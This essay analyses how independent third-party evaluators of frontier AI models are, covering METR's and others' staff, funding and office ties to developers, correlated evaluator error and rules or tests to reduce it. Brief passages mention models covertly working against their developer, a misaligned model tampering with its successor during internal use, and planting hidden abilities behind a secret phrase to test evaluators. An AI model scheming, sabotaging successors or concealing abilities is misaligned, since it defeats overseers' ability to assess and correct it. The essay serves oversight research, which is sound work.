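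Their training might push METR's three recruits in the same direction. Benton and Engels both worked on alignment at their companies, so they may share ideas about which dangers matter and what counts as evidence of them. Loyalty to a former employer would not have this effect, because the recruits' former employers compete with each other.

Evaluators also exchange people and ideas with one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce, according to Bak-Coleman. A reader would not learn of this connection from the two organizations' test results.

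### Donors, contracts and free tokens

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Two of the three government bodies that assess AI models or oversee their developers therefore pay METR, so its agreement with either of them would count less as a separate opinion.

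METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But the companies give it large numbers of free tokens for running their models. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt other work besides the assessment of its own models.

Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

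Apollo could lose future contracts if it displeased a developer, and METR could lose tokens and access. If these prospects affected their judgements, both evaluators would probably understate risk, so using both kinds of evaluator would not cancel the error.

Evaluators also share private funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling about $34.6 million. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood and METR both investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

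METR's connection to Coefficient Giving is less direct. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Under its previous name, the foundation also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming a separate nonprofit in 2023.

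Evaluators that share a funder can have a common weakness even if the funder doesn't influence their judgements. Stan reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan concludes that money for outside scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. If their value collapsed, several evaluators might have to cut back at once. METR has some protection, since its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

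### Working in the same buildings

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff from AI companies.

Since October 2026, six METR employees have also had workspace in Anthropic's offices and used its equipment, EconoTimes reports. They can learn things that Anthropic would not think to put in a report, but they will also hear its staff's explanations every day, perhaps before they have formed their own.

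Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The condition on dependence is harder to apply to METR than the one on shares, because METR's team needs Anthropic's computers, offices and permission to do its work.

### How ties could correlate errors

A small shared leaning can matter a good deal. Suppose that ties add the same error to every assessor's estimate, that we don't know its direction, and that its typical size (standard deviation) is s. Each assessor also makes a separate error of typical size t. The correlation between two assessors' errors is then:

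ρ = s² / (s² + t²)

If the shared error is typically half as large as the separate ones, ρ is 0.2, and five assessors are worth about 2.8 independent ones. If the shared and separate errors are typically equal in size, ρ is 0.5, and the five are worth about 1.7. Nobody knows s for AI assessors, but ties between them could increase it in at least four ways.

**Common training and assumptions.** People who learned the subject together may take the same things for granted. If they learned that AI will probably escape human control, they may treat ambiguous evidence as a warning and overstate the risk. Those who learned to measure ability with well-specified coding tasks may trust such tasks too much. A shared belief that computing power will limit progress, however much AI helps researchers, can instead make a group complacent.

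People disagree about how far METR draws on the existing safety community. In an online discussion about where the field's talent had gone, someone involved in METR's hiring said only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, and listed 14 of them. The METR side replied that many of these people had been students, grantmakers or policy staff, or had worked on safety only part-time.

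Both descriptions could be accurate, because one counts technical jobs and the other counts any involvement. The narrower count is reasonable for deciding whether METR has taken researchers away from other safety projects, which was the original subject of the discussion. The broader count is more useful for assessing correlated error, because a person can absorb a field's assumptions without holding a technical job in it, for example on a summer fellowship or while making grants.

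The discussion also suggested that other organizations hire from the same community as METR. The participant from METR named more than 20 people with several years of experience in technical safety work who had gone to Anthropic. Others mentioned Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute as major employers of people from that community. If so, a developer's safety team, a government institute and a nonprofit could all recruit people with similar expectations about AI.

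**Career hopes.** An evaluator who wants to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. Bak-Coleman, citing the disclosures METR published with its November assessment of Anthropic, points out that one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. This does not show that the talks changed anyone's judgement. The assessment found faster progress than Anthropic had reported, so any effect was not strong enough to keep METR's estimate in line with the company's.

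Career hopes would usually lead assessors to understate risk, and they could affect many assessors at once because only a few companies build the most capable models. Their effect on estimates of ability is less clear. Companies like to advertise capable models, and Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), an article for Axios, traces parts of today's evaluation systems to such marketing. An evaluator hoping to please a company might describe its models as very able but quite safe. The evaluator might prefer a lower ability score, though, if a high one would require costly safeguards.

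METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, which should make its staff less eager to leave. But as a nonprofit it has no owners, so it cannot offer shares as a company can. People also build careers in AI safety, and someone who wanted a job with a funder worried about AI might be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

**Fear of losing access** is the best documented of the four, because of METR's admission about judgement calls in its Frontier Risk Report. Softer criticism would understate risk, but METR did not say which way the calls went.

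A company's choice of which evaluators get access could produce the same error without anyone softening a judgement. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research at a company, and four evaluators honestly estimate the speed-up at 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4. Their average is correct. If the company stops working with the evaluator that reported 2.4, the average of the other three is about 1.9. If the company did this repeatedly over several years, it would be left with honest evaluators who tend to give low estimates.

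Anthropic has not treated METR this way so far. It gave METR much broader access five months after METR's harshest review. This one example cannot show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major product, or how other developers would respond to criticism.

**Informal agreement before publication.** Assessors who discuss their results before publishing may move their estimates closer together. Suppose the true speed-up is again 2, a developer estimates 1.6 and a reviewer estimates 2.4. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they publish 1.8 and 2.2. The average is still 2, but the gap has halved. If their errors were independent and equally large before the conversation, the errors now have a correlation of 0.6. A reader who assumes the estimates are independent will trust them too much.

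The average becomes less accurate when only the developer or only the reviewer moves towards the other's estimate. If the reviewer alone moves a quarter of the way, they publish 1.6 and 2.2, with an average of 1.9. Agreement before publication can therefore shift the published figures in either direction, towards whichever party moves less. It would probably understate risk when a developer can redact or veto the review, and overstate risk when a worried reviewer persuades the developer.

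Good arguments and social pressure can both lead people to change their positions. After METR and Anthropic both revised their drafts on sabotage in 2025, an outsider could not have told which had brought them closer together.

### Too close to the companies, or too worried about AI?

Critics disagree about the direction in which these ties bias assessors. Gyges is mainly concerned about ties to companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic could remove METR at any time. Gyges also argues that an accountant with METR's social ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and that free tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment.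 METR also has only about 35 employees to check a company that employs thousands.

Only some of this concerns correlated error. A shortage of staff would cause METR to miss things, but an evaluator's size doesn't determine whether it shares Anthropic's assumptions. The arguments about money and friendship are relevant because such ties would give METR a reason to see matters as Anthropic does. Gyges also accuses Amodei of bad faith, but the argument doesn't need this, since honest people with close ties can make the same mistake.

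Bak-Coleman describes a wider network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. These evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has published its own independence standard. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff helped write that standard. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had a similar relationship with the organisations that checked them for pollution.

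The comparison is strongest on public trust, which Bak-Coleman regards as part of independence. It is weaker as evidence of error, because an oil company's investors would gain from a lenient inspector, while a foundation that makes grants to reduce AI risks might prefer a strict one, even if its donors also own shares in Anthropic.

An assessor's ties to other companies could also bias it against the company under review. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has a stake, one of Goodfire's investors competes with OpenAI and could benefit from harsh findings about it. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

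Other critics think the ties make assessors too worried. Many of these ties run through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI safety. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, portrays evaluators as partisans who claim to be neutral. It compares them to researchers of online disinformation, whom the group accuses of promoting censorship. As evidence against METR, it cites the chief executive's views on immigration and the organization's work with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither shows whether METR's measurements are too high or too low.

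Curi reports that some White House officials, and some AI executives, consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies, and that critics have also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism. One example of a company tie is that a lead outside investigator in the Hugging Face investigation is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation was over. If so, the OpenAI tie did not exist during this investigation, but it would be relevant to any later assessment of OpenAI by the same investigator.

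The White House prefers that the industry police itself, according to Curi. Self-policing would not reduce the companies' influence, because the assessors would be the companies' own staff or people the companies had chosen. It might reduce the influence of effective altruism, though some of the companies' safety staff come from that community.

If both groups of critics are right, the two errors could partly cancel, or they could affect different parts of an assessment. Worry about AI might raise an evaluator's estimate of how fast a company is progressing, while closeness to the company might soften the evaluator's verdict on the danger. In November, METR judged that progress was faster than Anthropic had reported but that the risk was low. The two errors together would produce these verdicts, but so would a careful evaluation if both verdicts were true.

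### Can insiders' knowledge make up for their ties?

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials usually defend these ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained large models knows which records to request and which results look suspicious. METR would probably have learned less from its 11 weeks with Anthropic's data if nobody on its team had known how such a company works.

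This explains why ties are hard to avoid, but two well-informed insiders can still make the same mistake. The value of an outsider depends on how closely the insiders' errors are related. Suppose two insiders are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If readers give the less accurate estimate less weight, replacing one insider with an outsider whose errors are unrelated would improve the combined estimate as long as the outsider's typical error was less than twice an insider's. If the correlation were only 0.2, the outsider's typical error would have to be less than about 1.2 times an insider's.

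So the defence succeeds only if connected assessors make largely separate errors. There may also be more potential assessors than the companies suggest. Curi notes that many firms, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, already evaluate AI for clients, and Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture. These firms may know less than METR about autonomous research, but under the calculation a less accurate assessor could still be useful.

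METR's rule on donations prevents the most direct financial conflict, in which an Anthropic employee pays for a review of Anthropic. It does not cover investors in AI companies who give through a foundation, nor does it address friendship or shared training. The rule would therefore reduce some pressure to understate risk, but not any shared tendency to overstate it.

METR's other main safeguard is disclosure. The test in its conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything about a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and suggests that such a person would. He also notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited Cunningham with work on evaluations and infrastructure but did not list his recent job at OpenAI in its independence checklist.

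Disclosing conflicts of interest helps readers see where an error might come from. It doesn't show how large the error is, and often doesn't show its direction, so readers can treat an estimate as less certain but can't correct it. Critics could raise METR's social ties and the job talks largely because METR had disclosed them, so comparing evaluators by the number of conflicts they disclose would penalise the candid ones.

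METR has also been modest about its role. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, described that early work as informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. The statement predates METR's recent reviews and its move into Anthropic's offices. It addresses the charge that METR had exaggerated its authority, but not the concern that others now rely on METR as if it were an auditor.

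Some people at METR share part of the critics' concern. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk immature and argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Assessors' backgrounds matter most where evidence is ambiguous and readers cannot see it. A statistician with no ties to METR can recalculate a time horizon that METR publishes with its data, but no outsider can check a judgement based on Anthropic's private evidence in the same way.

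### Measuring the effect of ties

Bak-Coleman, Gyges and Curi document who has ties to whom, but none of them measures whether connected assessors make similar errors. Bak-Coleman says the point is the structure of the network, not the actions or intentions of individuals. A map of that structure can identify assessors whose agreement deserves a closer look, but a reader would need to know how correlated their errors are to calculate how much evidence their agreement provides.

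METR's record is mixed, and includes forecasts of acceleration that proved too low and a harsh review of Anthropic. This is evidence against a strong, constant bias in either direction, but METR could still have a weaker bias, or one that appears only when the evidence is unclear.

A direct test would need questions whose answers everyone will later accept, such as how a future model will score on a particular benchmark. Researchers could collect forecasts from many assessors and later check whether pairs with a common employer or funder erred in the same direction more often than other pairs. Ten assessors would give 45 pairs, but far less information than 45 independent observations, because each assessor would appear in nine pairs.

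Connected assessors also tend to use the same tests, so any similarity would be hard to attribute to their ties. The most useful comparisons would be between former colleagues who now use different methods and strangers who use the same method. Researchers could also follow people who change jobs. If Benton's forecasts had resembled those of his Anthropic colleagues and gradually came to resemble those of his METR colleagues, his workplace would be a more likely cause than his original training, although he would also have gained access to different evidence. Even a clear result would apply only to forecasts that can be checked against events, whereas ties may have more influence on broad judgements of risk, which may never have an agreed answer.

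## What independent assessment would require

An assessor with no ties to any developer can still repeat other assessors' mistakes by using their methods. Assessors have to do parts of the work differently from one another to make their errors less correlated. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists methodological independence separately from the other benefits of outside assessment, such as confirming a developer's safety claims.

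### Nine layers of an assessment

Assessors can share their work, or keep it separate, at each of these layers.

| Layer | What a separate version would look like | Shared error it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | The assessor sets its own threshold and publishes the estimate behind its verdict | A threshold in the wrong place, or a danger that no developer's policy covers |
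| Tasks | People who did not work on the existing suites write new tasks, including some that a computer cannot score | Missing kinds of work; subjects that models have practised |
| Human baselines | Other people do the tasks, recruited through other channels and paid by other rules | Recorded times that are too long or too short |
| Elicitation | The assessor builds its own scaffold and sets its own computing budget | A weak setup that hides ability |
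| Scoring | Human judges mark the work, or check a random sample of what AI graders passed | Faulty tests; graders with the same blind spots |
| Statistics | Someone else analyses the raw results with a different model | Mistakes in the code; a badly chosen curve |
| Model access | The assessor runs the models and chooses which versions and records to examine | Errors and gaps in what the developer supplies |
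| Staff | The team has different training and past employers | Common assumptions; hopes of the same jobs |
| Money | Neither developers nor the usual donors control the funding | Pressure to please the same people |

Staff and money affect an estimate only through choices made in the other layers. New staff will repeat most of the old errors if they run the old tasks, and even long-standing colleagues may avoid some of those errors by building a new task suite. Statistics is the easiest layer to separate, because anyone can fit another curve to METR's published data, but this removes relatively little error. In Barry's re-analysis, the choice of curve mattered less than the choice of tasks.

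Model access includes when an assessor sees the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, come too late for some dangers. A misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor while the company was using it internally. Assessors who saw only the final version would all miss this, however different their tests were.

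Evaluators disagree about who should define the risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This would encourage developers to make claims precise enough to be falsified, but it would also let them choose the questions. Cotra objects that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists with different incentives can check the evaluators too. Cotra's approach is better for reducing correlated error, because two evaluators who check the same claim will both overlook whatever it leaves out.

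### When a less accurate assessor helps

New assessors will often be less accurate than established ones, at least at first. Suppose two assessors' errors have typical sizes (standard deviations) a and b, and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is:

variance of the average = (a² + b² + 2ρab) / 4

If two established assessors both have errors of typical size 1, with a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 1.6)/4, or 0.90. If a newcomer replaces one of them, and the newcomer's errors have a typical size of 1.3 but a correlation of 0.1 with the remaining assessor's, the variance falls to (1 + 1.69 + 0.26)/4, or about 0.74.

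| Panel | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Two established assessors | 0.90 |
| Three established assessors | 0.87 |
| One established assessor and one newcomer | 0.74 |
| Two established assessors and one newcomer | 0.65 |

Adding the newcomer to the original pair helps far more than adding a third established assessor. But with a variance of 1.69, the newcomer would still be a poor choice as the only assessor.

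The advantage depends on the newcomer using different methods. If an equally inaccurate newcomer borrowed the established tasks, so that the correlation stayed at 0.8, the pair's variance would rise to 1.19. With errors of typical size 1.3, the replacement reduces the variance only if the correlation is below 0.35. Training new evaluators to copy METR's procedures could therefore make a panel less accurate until the new evaluators became as accurate as METR.

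With a correlation of 0.1, the newcomer's typical error can be up to about 1.5 times the established assessor's before the replacement stops helping. If readers give the less accurate estimate suitably less weight, the limit rises to about 2.3 times. But readers seldom know how accurate each assessor is, and the calculation assumes that errors average zero. If the newcomer's estimates were too low by 1 on average, the mixed pair's average squared error would be about 0.99, worse than the original pair's 0.90.

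### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An assessor may be able to change its tasks but not how they are run. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how. An assessor may set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, or only contribute tasks within someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests need.

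An evaluator that controls both the design and the execution of its tests has what Adan and colleagues call "constrained independence", because a lack of resources may still limit it. In "dependent innovation", the evaluator designs tests but needs other people's resources to run them. In "execution without design", it runs tests that others designed. In "extractive collaboration", it controls neither design nor execution and supplies labour, data or a few tasks to someone else's project.

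Adan and colleagues applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects. The two they rated highly independent, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment in tweets, controlled both design and infrastructure. No project that controlled only the design was rated above "partial". Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

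They also recorded the roles of ten members of the international network of institutes in its three published joint exercises, to find out whether scarce resources in Africa explained the pattern. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the UK did so in all three. Kenya wrote ten tasks for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. There is no record of Canada running models either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. The published reports may omit some of the members' work, and Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles.

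This framework concerns authority, which can differ from correlated error. Kenya's tasks covered risks that other institutes might have overlooked, so they could correct a shared omission even though Kenya did not run the tasks itself. But both countries' tasks depended on the same setup.

Adan and colleagues plan to study evaluators in high-income countries next. By their definitions, METR's position varies between assessments. METR designs and runs many of its tests of public models, although it uses tokens that the companies could withdraw. Its estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic is closer to dependent innovation, because METR controlled the analysis but Anthropic controlled the unreleased models and supplied their scores.

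### Rules against company influence

Most existing proposals try to protect evaluators from the companies they assess. For example, Adan and colleagues summarise the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, AEF-1, as requiring that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they control the scope, methods and presentation of their assessments. Evaluators can meet all of these conditions while using the same methods as each other.

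Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 also does not fully protect against company influence. Its employment check covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses people who recently left, finished a consulting contract or have a job offer. METR could therefore answer "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic while one evaluator was discussing a job there, although METR disclosed the talks separately. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

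The standard also forbids the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Evaluators must, however, disclose whether a competitor holds shares in them. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

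Closing these gaps would make it harder for a company to influence a verdict. It would do less to correct shared assumptions, since someone who left a developer five years ago may still think about AI much as their former colleagues do.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. It also asks each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. Published differences would give readers some idea of how much the choice of evaluator matters. However, the letter calls for these organisations to cover "a range of priority risk areas". If each covers a different area, readers will have no two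 answers to the same question to compare.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, and standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. They also think auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has chosen. Auditors could then use different methods, but they would not have to. The proposed "auditor of auditors" would mainly hold auditors to high standards, but it could also look for methods that many of them share.

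Other proposals address how evaluators are paid and chosen. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, finance them through industry fees and assign them to companies. Neutral assignment would prevent a company from keeping only the evaluators who tend to give low estimates. It could also reduce correlated error if the clearinghouse deliberately chose auditors with different methods.

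American lawmakers have begun to provide for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law that lets such bodies earn official status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. An Illinois law requires large developers to have annual audits from 2028 by outside auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. Neither condition requires two auditors to work differently, and if official requirements set a threshold in the wrong place, all auditors could end up using it.

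| Rule | Protects against company influence? | Produces different methods? |
|---|---|---|
| No control by the developer; disclosure of conflicts | Yes | No |
| Cooling-off periods | Yes | Slightly, if they bring in people with other backgrounds |
| Editorial control and limits on redaction | Yes | No, but readers can see more of the methods |
| Pooled funding | Yes, if companies cannot direct it | Only if the fund pays for them |
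| Neutral assignment of auditors | Yes | Only if the body that assigns them makes this a goal |
| Auditors choose their own measures | Yes | Possibly |
| Several evaluators publish their differences | Partly | Possibly, if they answer the same question |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with more access than outsiders usually get. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

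According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work will include alignment assessments, attempts to make models misbehave and tests of safeguards. Some of this may overlap with METR's work. If Accenture and METR judged the same question separately, with their own tests, Anthropic could compare the findings of two teams with quite different backgrounds. But Accenture has a closer commercial relationship with Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture might therefore make fewer of METR's mistakes but be under more pressure to please Anthropic.

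OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are mostly different:

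- Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will examine the inside of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and intends to assess its monitoring separately.
- Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests.

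If all four groups report no serious problem, their agreement will be weaker evidence than if they had all answered the same question, although Apollo's and METR's work may overlap enough for some comparison. None of them has been assigned to measure how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will have six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can use some of their own tests, which helps with independence at the task layer. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals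 affected its conclusions.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. METR relied partly on interviews for evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic, so a similar rule there could have given Anthropic more control over the public case.

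Embedding can also make assessors' methods more alike. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on earlier work in which Apollo and OpenAI tested ways of training models not to scheme. That experience should help Apollo recognise weaknesses, but both organisations may have learned to look for the same kinds of scheming. A second evaluator who had not worked with OpenAI would be a useful check on Apollo's assessment of scheming.

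### Checks that could expose shared errors

In a blind repeat, a second team assesses the same model without knowing the first team's result. The second team cannot keep looking for faults until it gets the expected answer, as Birge thought physicists had done with the speed of light. But two blind teams that use the same faulty tasks will still agree. Organisers could find out how much each shared part of the assessment, such as the tasks, affects the result by changing one part at a time.

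Suppose many pairs of blind teams estimate how much AI has sped up research at various companies. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2 when a pair shares tasks and 0.6 when the teams use separate tasks, so its variance is 0.04 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The extra 0.32 comes from two separate task errors, each with a variance of 0.16. Each team's other separate errors have a variance of 0.02, half of the 0.04 found when tasks are shared. The correlation between the errors of teams that share tasks is therefore at least 0.16/0.18, or about 0.89. It could be higher, because a fault common to every task suite would not affect these differences.

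Assessors can also record their verdicts before they confer. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down their questions and methods before testing, explain any later changes, and distinguish planned tests from exploratory ones in their reports. Assessors could similarly give their first estimates and reasons to a third party. If the details were confidential, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which would not reveal the contents but would later prove that nobody had changed them. Readers of the final report could then tell how closely the assessors had agreed before talking. METR already does part of this by reviewing the original version of Anthropic's reports. Recording verdicts early cannot remove the influence of anything the assessors had all read beforehand.

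Tests with deliberately hidden abilities could measure shared errors directly, because the organisers would know the right answer. They could train a capable model to do badly at certain research tasks unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, then ask several assessors what the model can do. Some models should have no hidden ability, so that an assessor cannot succeed by always claiming to have found one. This resembles the proficiency tests used in forensic laboratories, which Kalkar and colleagues suggest using to check evaluators' skills.

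Suppose each of two assessors misses the planted ability in 20% of models. Both will miss it in 4% of models if their misses are unrelated, and in 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. With 20 planted models, the organisers would expect about one joint miss in the first case and two or three in the second, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart. With 100 models, they would expect 4 and 12.

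Training 100 variants of one model might be affordable, but the variants could share a quirk that made the planted ability unusually easy or hard to find. A model that conceals an ability without being deliberately trained to might also hide it differently from one that was. The method mainly tests elicitation and scoring. It would not show whether the tasks represent AI research, because the organisers would have to choose which tasks count as research when they planted the ability.

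The cheapest check is a published list of what each verdict borrowed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record of who carried out an evaluation, its scope and methods, the resources available, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it. A list of borrowed evidence could be part of such a record. For METR's main public estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, it might look like this:

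| Layer | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Definition of the quantity | METR |
| Tasks | Public benchmarks and Anthropic's internal ones |
| Human baselines | None in the index |
| Elicitation and scoring | Anthropic, for its own models |
| Statistics | Epoch's index method, as adapted by Anthropic; METR's analysis of the trend |
| Model access | Scores from Anthropic, without direct use of unreleased models |
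| Staff | METR |
| Money | METR's donors, plus free tokens from AI companies |

A reader could tell from such a list that METR's estimate checks Anthropic's analysis of the benchmark scores but not the scores themselves. If another assessor published a list with the same entries for tasks and scoring, the reader would know to give that assessor's agreement little extra weight.

### What separate assessments would cost

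Separate human baselines would cost little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation. METR's original paper used 2,529 hours of human work, which would cost roughly $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses at $50 to $100 an hour. Three attempts at each of 100 week-long tasks would take 12,000 hours and cost up to $1.2 million. Designing good tasks and finding enough skilled people to spend a week on each would be harder than funding the work.

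Experienced evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire, and quote a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that it could become an ideological "monoculture". New organisations that recruit from this pool would add assessors without making their errors much less correlated. Long cooling-off periods would shrink the pool further, at least until more people had trained elsewhere. Economists, statisticians and scientists who use AI in their own research could add different expertise, but they would need help to understand a developer's records.

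Every additional team with access to unreleased models also increases the risk of a leak. Developers could limit this risk by dividing the work, because outsiders can write tasks, time human workers and develop scoring rules without seeing anything confidential. An embedded team could then run the tasks for the outsiders and keep them from the developer, so that nobody could train a model on them. The outsiders would depend on the embedded team, much as Kenya depended on Singapore, and any weakness in that team's elicitation would remain. But the tasks, human timings and scoring rules would come from outside the embedded team, and nobody else would need access to the models.

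Comparability is harder to keep when assessors use different methods. The international network of institutes has been moving towards common ones. NAAIMES (2026), its shared guidance for evaluators, is part of an effort to build internationally recognised ways of measuring AI, and AISI expects agreed practices to make evaluations easier to compare. Sharing tasks and graders would help readers compare models, but could spread one mistake across ten members. Common rules for reporting settings and uncertainty would also help readers, and would not make errors more correlated.

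As a compromise, assessors could run a small common suite alongside their own tests. If two assessors got different results on the common suite, the cause would probably be their elicitation or scoring. If their results agreed there but differed on their own tests, the tasks would be the more likely cause. Assessors would need to keep the common suite unchanged long enough to compare successive models, and replace it before the best models solved nearly everything in it.
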